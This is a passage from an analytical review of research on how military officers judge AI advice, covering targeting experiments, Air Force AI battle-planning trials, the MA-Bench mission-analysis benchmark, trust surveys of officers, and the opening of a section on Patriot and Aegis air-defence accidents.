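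### Preferring a human adviser

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to the situation in a targeting headquarters. The researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether personnel would defer more to intelligence from AI or rely more on human assessments.

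*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes a slightly weaker claim, that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

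This is the largest of the experiments with military participants, and it counts against the idea that officers defer to a computer just because it is a computer. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. He also calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

People who prefer human advisers can still miss a machine's errors. Suppose two groups of officers each review the same 100 proposed strikes, of which 20 are mistakes. The group that believes the proposals come from human analysts approves 90. The group that believes they come from software approves 75, including 12 of the mistakes. The second group trusts software less than people, yet it still approves most of the mistaken strikes. If careful checking would have caught them, those officers showed automation bias despite preferring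 human analysts.

The preference may not be algorithm aversion in the strict sense either. Distrusting the machine makes officers' decisions worse only if its advice would have improved them. A commander may be right to demand stronger evidence from software before risking many civilian lives, particularly if the software is new. Researchers would have to know which strikes the participants should have approved before calling the lower approval rate a mistake.

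The same uncertainty affects the result about explanations. When fuller information raises approval of the machine's proposals to the level for human proposals, officers may be approving more good strikes, more bad ones, or both. Romeo and Conti found in their review that explanations often made systems more acceptable without improving decisions. The Israeli result is encouraging if the extra detail gave people facts they could check, but worrying if it only made the proposal look more thorough.

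Other researchers have not found a general preference for human advisers. In Tossell's robot experiment and the aircraft task, cadets changed their answers about as often for a machine as for a person. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for an algorithm when it was described as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced analyst.

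The stakes may explain why Israeli personnel responded differently. Misidentifying an aircraft in the survey scenario harms nobody, but approving a strike with high collateral damage means accepting that civilians will die. Shereshevsky argues that people become more reluctant to rely on machines as the stakes rise. Holbrook's results are hard to reconcile with this view, since participants deferred heavily despite the warning about children.

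Both results could, however, reflect a reluctance to kill rather than distrust of the software, since an officer uneasy about civilian deaths might refuse the strike even if they trusted the software. A useful further test would have the software advise against a strike that officers were inclined to approve. If they ignored this advice more often than the same advice from a human analyst, distrust of machines would be the better explanation. If they followed it readily, they were probably being cautious about killing.

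Even a real preference for human analysts would not necessarily reduce the number of strikes. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. If officers approved the AI system's targets at half the rate they approved the analysts' targets, they would still approve far more of the AI system's targets over a year.

### Why the results differ

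The five main experiments differ in whom they tested and in what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Changed answers, for better or worse | 23% of rounds with advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 in a laboratory, 423 online | Changed answers after a robot disagreed | 58% and 67% |
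| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | Changes to follow wrong advice | About 8% and 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Correct decisions with right, wrong or no labels | No detectable difference |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | Strikes approved on a machine's or a human's word | Fewer on the machine's word, until people had fuller information |

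Some of the conflict disappears when the percentages are calculated on the same basis. Members of the public changed their answers in 23 per cent of all rounds but in perhaps 46 per cent of disagreements, which is much closer to what Holbrook found. The Israeli result does not contradict Holbrook's, because Holbrook's participants had no human adviser to prefer.

A real difference remains between the people who deferred to a random robot most of the time and the trainees who were hardly influenced by labels. The most likely explanation is how much people could see for themselves. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image that had flashed past. Those in the aircraft task had several seconds to compare a partly hidden shape with a guide, and the Australian trainees watched a person for up to 20 seconds. People deferred least when they had the most evidence of their own, and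 within Holbrook's experiments the least confident participants deferred.

The blurred clips directly tested this explanation and did not confirm it, but 27 trainees were too few to provide strong evidence against it. Even the blurred footage gave trainees more to look at than Holbrook's participants had.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees ignored the labels partly because they had heard beforehand that labels could be wrong. But Holbrook's robot also told people that it could make mistakes, and they followed it anyway. It may matter more that the trainees could see the program's mistakes for themselves. Someone who sees the word "gun" beside what is plainly a phone has direct evidence of an error, which a general warning doesn't provide. Holbrook's participants could not spot errors this way because they received no feedback and could not look at the symbols again.

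If this is right, the same officer could behave like the Australian trainees in one part of a shift and like Holbrook's participants in another. The officer can easily overrule a machine's label on a clear image of a vehicle, but in judging whether a man belongs to an armed group, the officer depends on the machine about as much as someone trying to recall a symbol shown for a fraction of a second. The officer might well feel equally independent in both cases.

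In all four experiments that controlled the accuracy of a machine's factual advice, the machine was right about half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. This design lets researchers collect many errors quickly, but armed forces would be unlikely to buy such a system. Earlier laboratory work found that people check a consistently reliable machine less than an erratic one. The cadets rejected about 92 per cent of wrong advice in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. They might be much less vigilant after a month with a program that had been right 19 times out of 20.

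None of these experiments combined serving officers, a mostly accurate program, known errors and enough time for habits to form. A researcher who ran one could also tell half of the officers that the advice came from human analysts, and then calculate *D*, the share of wrong recommendations refused minus the share of right ones refused, for each group. Suppose officers refused 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones when told they came from software, but 50 and 5 per cent when told they came from analysts. They would be harder on the software in both respects, as the Israeli personnel were, but *D* would be 0.50 for software and 0.45 for analysts, so their distrust of the software would have made them slightly better at telling its good advice from its bad.

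Even that experiment would miss part of how a headquarters works if participants decided alone, as nearly everyone did in these studies. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they propose experiments with teams to study this. An officer who followed such an instruction would make the same errors as one who had stopped paying attention, but training the officer to be more sceptical would not correct the procedure that caused them.

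## Machine-written plans in exercises and wargames

The cadets and trainees in those experiments judged one aircraft or one stranger at a time. An officer who reviews a machine-written plan has to judge many connected choices at once, and one of them may be wrong while the rest are sound. Since 2024, the US military has tested several programs that propose a whole course of action. The trials show that these programs are fast and can produce good plans, but they provide much less evidence about whether officers notice the bad ones.

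### How a language model writes a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory that uses GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial language model. Standing instructions tell the model to act as a commander's assistant and include short extracts from doctrine, such as a list of the forms of manoeuvre. The user adds the objective, a description of the terrain, and the type and map position of every friendly and enemy unit. The model can then return several plans within seconds. Each plan has a name, a paragraph of strategy and one command for every friendly unit, either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets or to attack a particular enemy unit.

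The user picks a plan, types a correction and gets a new version. In the laboratory's test, the researchers typed the same two corrections every time. In the first, they ordered both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. In the second, they sent a scout unit to hold one bridge and split the ground force into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery. The fixed wording made the comparison fair, but it meant that no commander was reacting to the plan on the screen.

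The test used a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and take an objective from 17 enemy units. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit that died or retreated across a bridge. The best version of COA-GPT scored on average 3.4 per cent less than a human expert, even though the expert steered the units throughout the battle and COA-GPT gave each unit only a single command at the start. But COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods did, and Goecks and Waytowich think the single command may be why.

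The enemy in this game hardly reacted. Its ground units defended fixed positions and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army officer, uses COA-GPT as a case study to warn against relying on numbers to plan wars. He draws on Clausewitz's point that two opponents keep reacting to each other, so neither can predict what its own actions will achieve. An enemy that hardly reacts removes that difficulty. The scoring also has a judgement about losses built into it, since losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit scores zero, however many units the commander can spare.

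In NATO's procedure, the staff wargame the plans before the commander chooses one, but COA-GPT simulates a plan only after the commander has approved it. Before the simulation, the main argument that the plan is feasible is a paragraph written by the same model that wrote the plan. Developers could easily move the simulation before the approval step.

### The first two Air Force trials

The US Air Force held three trials of about two weeks each in Las Vegas in 2025, under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams from industry and the Air Force built tools for one part of battle management, and military operators tried them out. Battle management is the work of deciding which aircraft, weapons and sensors to use against which problem. Nearly all the figures on the trials come from Air Force officers or the service's own press articles.

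In DASH-1, held in April, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the machines made about as many errors as people did. Because the run with AI always came second, practice may explain part of the gain.

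In DASH-2, held in July, the tools matched weapons to targets. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that they made recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

Estimates of how much faster the AI was than human staff vary. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team running the trial, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI had generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to write three. From these numbers, Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in plans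 per minute. Ohlund's lower figure may include time that operators spent working with the tool.

General Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said a tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud over the target. An operator has to know how the sensor works and what the weather is to spot this error, which is less obvious than sending tanks on an air mission.

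Ohlund said that the software's error rates were similar to people's, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. If so, roughly two-thirds or more of that tool's bad recommendations had a single cause, and an operator is likely to get several bad recommendations at once. If the first option on a cloudy day relies on an infrared weapon, the next four may too, and the operator will not find the mistake by comparing the five.

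### Reviewing 6,000 options

The tools produced 6,000 options in one hour, or about 300 for each of the 20 problems. At ten seconds per option, reading them all would take nearly 17 hours. An operator who divided that one hour equally among the problems would have three minutes for each, enough to read 18 options.

No operator would try to read every recommendation, because the tools ranked them and often gave reasons for the ranking. At ten seconds each, reading the top five for each problem would take about 17 minutes, but ten seconds is hardly enough to check an option. If looking up the sensor and the weather takes two minutes, the operator can check only 30 options in the hour, or one or two per problem, so the ranking largely determines the choice.

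Being too suspicious of a machine does less harm when it offers a long list than when it makes a single recommendation. An officer who wrongly refuses a good target may lose the chance to strike it, but an operator who wrongly rejects a good plan can take the next one, provided there is time to look further and the next plan doesn't share a fault with the first.

The tools can also suggest options the operator would not have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a space-based sensor might do the job without endangering the aircraft. He also said he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would therefore tend to have the most trouble checking the suggestions that were most useful to him.

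### Ninety-seven per cent against forty-eight

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. A plan for a bomber attack, for instance, had to cover the route and the supporting refuelling, intelligence and jamming. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human plans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of them met the same standard.

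Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put the operators under time pressure. Some participants were fairly junior, including an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To keep the trial unclassified, the organisers also used approximations instead of the real performance data that operators normally use. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and under pressure the humans often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

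The company with the best tool had prepared the data for its program, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing this as the data changed. The comparison also favours the machines, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, would have been fairer.

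The 97 per cent figure also provides little evidence about faults like the one General Claude described after DASH-2, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff added the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. There is little research on the other 12. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes software that follows doctrine through the entire planning cycle as "largely unexplored".

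The result still has some value despite these caveats, because junior people in war also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. A tool like the best one in DASH-3 could help them greatly in those conditions. But the trial is a poor guide to how the same tool would compare with experienced staff doing a job they had rehearsed.

The published results have a larger gap, which is that they compare the plans but do not show whether people caught the bad ones. The best tool produced about three bad plans in every hundred, and its score would have been 97 per cent whether the operators approved all three or rejected them. People who wrote valid plans only 48 per cent of the time may also have trouble recognising an invalid one, although finding a flaw is often easier than writing a flawless plan.

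First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that she had begun as a sceptic but trusted the tool more after finding that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have grown because she was learning how good the tool was, or because she was getting used to it. To tell the difference, the organisers could have planted bad plans and calculated *D*, the measure of how well reviewers tell good advice from bad.

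### Later trials

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a trial called MASH. One recommended what action to take against a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third added the support needed to make a full plan. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six with the tool, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data were still being analysed but early trends were similar to those of previous trials.

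Mistakes can build up when tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent and uncorrected, all three will be right about 91 per cent of the time. With 13 steps, the figure falls to about 67 per cent. Operators would catch some of these mistakes, but an early one may be hard to spot once later tools have built a sensible-looking plan around it.

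The MASH operators' job was to find weaknesses in the tools, and the developers sat directly behind them. They were probably more alert than officers who have used a tool for months without trouble, since experiments suggest that people check a reliable machine less.

Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that its designers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, and that Ohlund spoke of moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The article does not give the percentage of plans that were valid. That figure would mean less here than in DASH-3, because competent officers can disagree about which plan is acceptable when a problem has no perfect answer.

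### What the program leaves out

The operators in the DASH trials started from problems written by the organisers. A staff normally has to work out the problem first, by reading its orders and the intelligence and deciding what the mission requires. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this step, known as mission analysis. The models wrote briefs on ten imaginary crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and another AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items.

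The best of 20 models got 62 per cent of the items right. The 16 models in the main comparison made 58 per cent of the required points when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 per cent when they had to infer it. They did worst at identifying what information the commander would need for later decisions.

About six in ten of the missed points were omissions, and fewer than two in a hundred were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one scenario, the documents named seven partner governments, but a model's brief referred to "willing regional partners". A staff could not plan from that phrase, though an officer could read it without noticing the problem. Each brief also contained about four mistakes in what it did state, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

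These scores cannot show whether the models are worse than a human staff. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not collect any human briefs, since writing one takes a planning team a week or more. Experts also disagree about what a good brief contains. Four trained planners who graded the same 190 items split two against two on 26 of them. A 3,000-word limit also cut many of the models' briefs short, though removing it did not change the models' ranking much.

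The 97 per cent from DASH-3 and the 62 per cent from MA-Bench are compatible, because a program can write a workable plan for a problem it is given and still miss much when it has to define the problem itself.

### Anchoring on the first plan

Anchoring is the influence of a first proposal on later thinking, even after reasons to doubt it appear. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an apparent case at the US Army War College. On 18 July 2025, officers on a staff course played a wargame with Donovan, a Scale AI planning assistant that ran the language model GPT-4o. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the start because of problems in an earlier experiment, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

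Donovan's plan looked sound but did not allow for limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the program, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the flawed plan delayed the team's corrections and nearly made the team lose the game.

The episode combines two problems that are easy to confuse. Trusting the plan because a machine had approved it is automation bias. Being slow to abandon it may be ordinary anchoring, which a colonel's whiteboard sketch could also have caused. To separate the two, researchers could give several teams the same flawed plan, tell half of them that a colleague wrote it, and time how long each team takes to drop it. They could also have some teams draft their own plan first, to see whether those teams drop the flawed one sooner.

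Wilcox and Metcalf's other example comes from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists wrote American policy proposals after a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such programs cannot, by their nature, reason about things for which they have no precedent. The exercise does not support so broad a conclusion. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students missed it too, and a program may simply keep to the question it receives. The newer models in MA-Bench made a third of the judgements that no document stated, so they can infer some things they are not told, though not reliably. The exercise is better evidence that a program may miss the same things as its users.

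Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They report on one team in one game and one class in one exercise, with no comparison groups. The article's opening scene, in which an AI gives a tired lieutenant colonel 60 seconds to authorise a strike over the Baltic, is fiction and can't be cited as a finding.

Small Wars Journal (2026) reports better results from another Army exercise, a November 2025 wargame at the Command and General Staff College, where AI helped planners get through more work and helped novices apply doctrine more deeply. This is compatible with what happened at the War College, because a novice may well learn from a program's orderly draft how a plan should look and then find it hard to imagine a different one.

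### Whether choosing is still planning

Machine-written plans may seem to change little for a general, since commanders have long chosen among plans that others wrote. Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer who prepares options for a superior, and wants it to give the right commander "the highest quality menu of decisions".

The change is greater for the staff. Officers who build three plans by hand usually learn why a fourth would not work. A planner who picked the infrared weapon herself knows that the plan depends on a clear sky and will reconsider when cloud moves in, but an officer who took the same plan from a list may not know this. The program can write a new plan in seconds, which makes up for this only if the connection holds and somebody realises that the cloud matters and tells the program. Under mission command, subordinates who have to improvise also need to know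 why the plan takes the form it does.

Whether an officer using these programs is still planning depends largely on what the officer contributes. In the COA-GPT test, the two typed corrections determined where the scout went and how the ground force divided. Whoever thought of them was planning, even though the program wrote out the orders. Nguyen described something similar when she called the AI's output a starting point to build from. An operator who accepts the first option because it is first is not planning in this sense, and that would be easy to do with 300 options per problem and three minutes to choose.

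Wilcox and Metcalf argue that planners must "own" the problem, because a person will have to brief the plan and live with the consequences. A headquarters could test this in an exercise by having some officers build a plan by hand and others choose one from a program's list. The organisers would then switch the program off, close a bridge, and ask each group which parts of the plan would now fail and what to do instead. If those who chose a plan answered as well as those who built one, choosing would have given them the understanding they needed.

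## What officers say they would trust

Researchers can use surveys to ask officers about systems that no army has bought yet, and to reach colonels who would never take part in a two-week trial. They have mainly used surveys to find out what would make an officer trust military AI. Officers say fairly consistently that they want precise systems that spare civilians and keep a person involved. It is much less certain that the officers who say this would reject more of a machine's bad recommendations.

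### How a conjoint experiment works

Most officers will say that precision, human control and civilian safety all matter to them if a researcher asks directly. To find out how much each one matters, researchers can use a conjoint experiment, in which officers read descriptions of invented systems whose features vary at random and give each system one overall rating.

In a hypothetical example, the descriptions vary only in precision and autonomy, and officers rate each system from 1 to 5. They give a precise, supervised system an average of 4.2 and a precise, autonomous one 3.8. They give an imprecise, supervised system 3.6 and an imprecise, autonomous one 2.8. Precise systems average 4.0 and imprecise ones 3.2, so precision raises the average rating by 0.8 points. Autonomy likewise lowers it by 0.6. Autonomy lowers the rating by only 0.4 when the system is precise but by 0.8 when it isn't,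 which statisticians call an interaction. The method works with many more features, because random assignment balances out the other features when each one's effect is measured, even if nobody sees every combination.

### What moved the ratings

In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reports a conjoint experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers. Each participant read nine descriptions of "a new AI-enabled military technology" that the US Army was using in a large war, and after each one rated their trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

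The descriptions varied nine features: the platform (ground, air or space), the purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian casualties, the number of friendly soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had the technology. Lushenko's earlier summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample, meaning those he could reach, and do not represent American officers in general.

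Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The right-hand column below shows the main effects converted back to points on the original scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
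| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Civilian harm had by far the largest effect, but it also varied the most across the descriptions. Civilian casualties ranged from two or fewer to a figure one officer recalled as between one and two thousand, while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. A narrower range of casualties would probably have produced a smaller effect. Some officers also weighed harm to civilians against harm to soldiers, and one would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American troops.

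Officers trusted systems that shared control with a human more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones. Their average trust rating was 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. They objected most strongly to autonomy when the system carried out strikes.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but American regulation did almost as well, averaging 0.66 against 0.67, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is better evidence that officers prefer some rules to none than that they care who writes them.

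The platform and the other countries using the technology made no detectable difference to officers' average trust, but the average could hide disagreement. Lushenko had expected officers to trust a technology more if an adversary also used it, but some wrote that this made them less confident, and one pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures. If others reacted as Lushenko expected, the opposing reactions would have cancelled out in the average.

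Nearly all the averages he reports, including the one for fully autonomous systems, are above 0.5, the midpoint between distrust and trust. Only the highest level of civilian casualties brought the average below 0.5, to 0.47. These results don't fit well with his description of the officers as sceptical. The officers seem to have mildly trusted most of what they read about, though one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

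### Rank, age and nationality

Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, and suggests that long service gives senior officers a common outlook. The sample is too small to say much about this, because the comparison rests on fewer than 100 people, most of them majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents. Collecting nine ratings from each officer helps in comparing features, since every officer sees many of them, but it doesn't help in comparing ranks, since each officer has only one.

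Lushenko found a larger gap in November 2023 after giving the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with inaccurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission. Cadets are younger and grew up with digital technology, and they have never had to answer for a mistaken strike. The survey cannot show which of these differences matters more.

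In a separate study, Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked American cadets about AI at different levels of command and with different kinds of oversight. According to Lushenko's 2026 article, the cadets distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and did not endorse handing decisions over entirely to machines. Lushenko, Sparrow and the philosopher Adam Henschke discuss younger people's attitudes in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*. Lushenko thinks cadets can be trained to trust machines that direct soldiers in combat. Sparrow warns against deferring to "digital natives", because people who grow up with a technology may understand it better or may have stopped noticing what is wrong with it. Henschke adds that how much people trust a system is a separate question from how much trust it deserves.

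Lushenko also cites research on British officers as evidence that they judge AI by largely the same factors as Americans. But that research, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance above the normal range. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about ethical principles for augmentation, such as informed consent, dignity and privacy. An officer's views on altering a soldier's body are weak evidence of whether that officer would trust a target list produced by AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) is more relevant because it draws on interviews with British defence practitioners about AI in battlefield command. It identifies legal accountability and the limits of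 the technology as obstacles, but interviews of this kind cannot show how many officers hold a view.

Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those invited, for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The officers responded to a statement that they could rely directly on an AI system's common operational picture, the shared display of where forces are and what they are doing. Many said they could if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they understood. Others wanted a human to help interpret the picture, or thought that such trust would have to wait for better technology.

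Turunen and Keinonen conclude that officers strongly support AI in demanding military tasks as long as a human stays "on the loop". Yet in many of their comments, the officers insist that a human always have the last word, which sounds more like a human "in the loop", though the phrase "human involvement" covers both.

Opinion in Finland may also be changing. In autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage. The 2023 students were a different group, so the change could partly reflect who was on the course. Even so, it is a reason to treat Lushenko's ratings with caution, since they are now three years old and predate the systems officers use today.

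### Supporting a system without trusting it

In October 2023 Lushenko ran a separate experiment at the two war colleges, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies that…* (2023). The rest of the title is about officers not trusting these technologies. Officers read about a technology that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a description that specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it separately.

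For strategic decisions under machine oversight, officers' trust fell by 18.8 per cent compared with the baseline, and their support fell by 18.3 per cent. Machine oversight of tactical decisions is called "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs and the humans carry out its orders. Support for this arrangement was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline, higher than for any other arrangement, and significantly higher than trust in it.

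Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". ANU's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in Australia, attributes it partly to the benefits people expect. On the podcast he gave another explanation, that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders keep telling them AI will decide future wars.

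Officers may have consistent reasons to support a program they do not trust. One might expect it to misidentify three launchers in ten but still want it because the present method misses half of them. Another might support it only because opposing a general's favourite project is bad for a career. Both would report high support and low trust. To distinguish these reasons, a researcher could ask each officer how accurate the program would have to be before they supported it, and then tell half of the officers that senior commanders had doubts about it. Support based on an officer's own estimate should hardly change.

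Fear of falling behind may also lead officers to trust AI, but the evidence is mixed. Officers who believed the United States had to adopt the technology because other countries were doing so tended to trust it more. In the conjoint experiment, however, telling officers that China or Russia had a technology did not raise their trust in it. Perhaps officers who are keen on AI are also more likely to believe in an arms race.

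The gap between supporting a system and trusting it matters in a headquarters because the people who approve a purchase often don't use the product. If a colonel supports a targeting program without trusting it, a captain on the night shift may know only that the army has adopted it and assume that someone senior has checked it.

### What the ratings measure

Lushenko defines trust as using a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably, and he relates this to calibrated trust. His survey measures trust more loosely. Its descriptions told officers how precise the system was and how many civilians it had harmed, but an officer with a real recommendation has to decide before knowing either. Officers might also give a low rating to a system that caused a thousand civilian casualties because they disapprove of the result, even if they are quite sure the system would do the same again.

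The survey also did not ask about advice, and officers can overrule a program that only recommends a strike. In *Trust but verify* (2024), part of a debate about autonomous weapons, Lushenko presented the findings as evidence about working with AI in a war against a near-equal adversary. The 2026 article presents them as evidence about strategic decision-making. He argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

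Lushenko acknowledges that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It is hard to guess whether those conditions would make officers trust a machine more or less than they say they would, since people in one laboratory study checked a decision aid more carefully when sleep-deprived than when rested. A questionnaire also leaves out pressure from superiors, such as a colonel telephoning to ask why a major is hesitating over a target.

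Respondents may also give the answer their profession expects. Conjoint experiments offer some protection, because an officer can attribute a low rating to any of nine features. That helps less when the approved answer is obvious, and American officers learn throughout their careers that they must protect civilians and keep humans responsible for killing. Lushenko expects this pressure to be powerful in armed forces, where leaders set the norms. Officers may also hold these views sincerely but not act on them when they are tired and making real decisions.

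Other research gives reason to doubt that officers would act as they say. Defense One reports that Americans generally trust AI less than Chinese people do but are often willing to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Some of Tossell's cadets questioned a computer's grasp of morality, but as a group they followed a robot about as often as a human. But stated attitudes sometimes match behaviour. The Finnish officers said that testing would increase their trust, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found West Point cadets more willing to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

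### Linking attitudes to decisions

To find out what an officer's stated trust predicts, researchers need trust ratings and decisions from the same people. They could survey officers before an exercise, then have the software log each recommendation, whether the officer opened the original image, how long the decision took, and whether the officer accepted, changed or overrode the recommendation. The organisers would plant some wrong recommendations so that they knew the right answers in those cases. They would also randomly assign some shifts to a short deadline, a night without sleep or a senior officer in the room. Officers would need a guarantee that their superiors could not see their individual results, or they would behave as if under inspection.

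Even if officers' stated trust strongly predicted how often they accept recommendations, an army that used it to choose reviewers could choose the wrong ones. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One said in a survey beforehand that she distrusts the software, and she refuses 30 wrong recommendations and 270 right ones. The other said that he trusts it, and he refuses 60 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones. Their answers correctly predicted that she would refuse more. But she refuses 30% of the wrong recommendations and 30% of the right ones, so her *D* is zero. He refuses 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, so his is 0.55. As a result, she approves 70 wrong recommendations and he approves 40.

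## Air-defence accidents: Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews have worked with machine recommendations for decades. Their systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, help to classify them, and guide missiles against those that seem hostile. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, official investigators often reconstruct the event almost second by second from recorded data and testimony. Their inquiries document how trained people responded to a machine's output when they believed they were under attack, which surveys and exercises cannot do.

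Three accidents involving two American systems have shaped the field. In 2003, batteries of the US Army's Patriot, a mobile land-based system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Navy's Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner. The inquiries only partly support the common reading that the Patriot cases illustrate automation bias and the *Vincennes* illustrates its opposite.

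### How the Army came to trust Patriot

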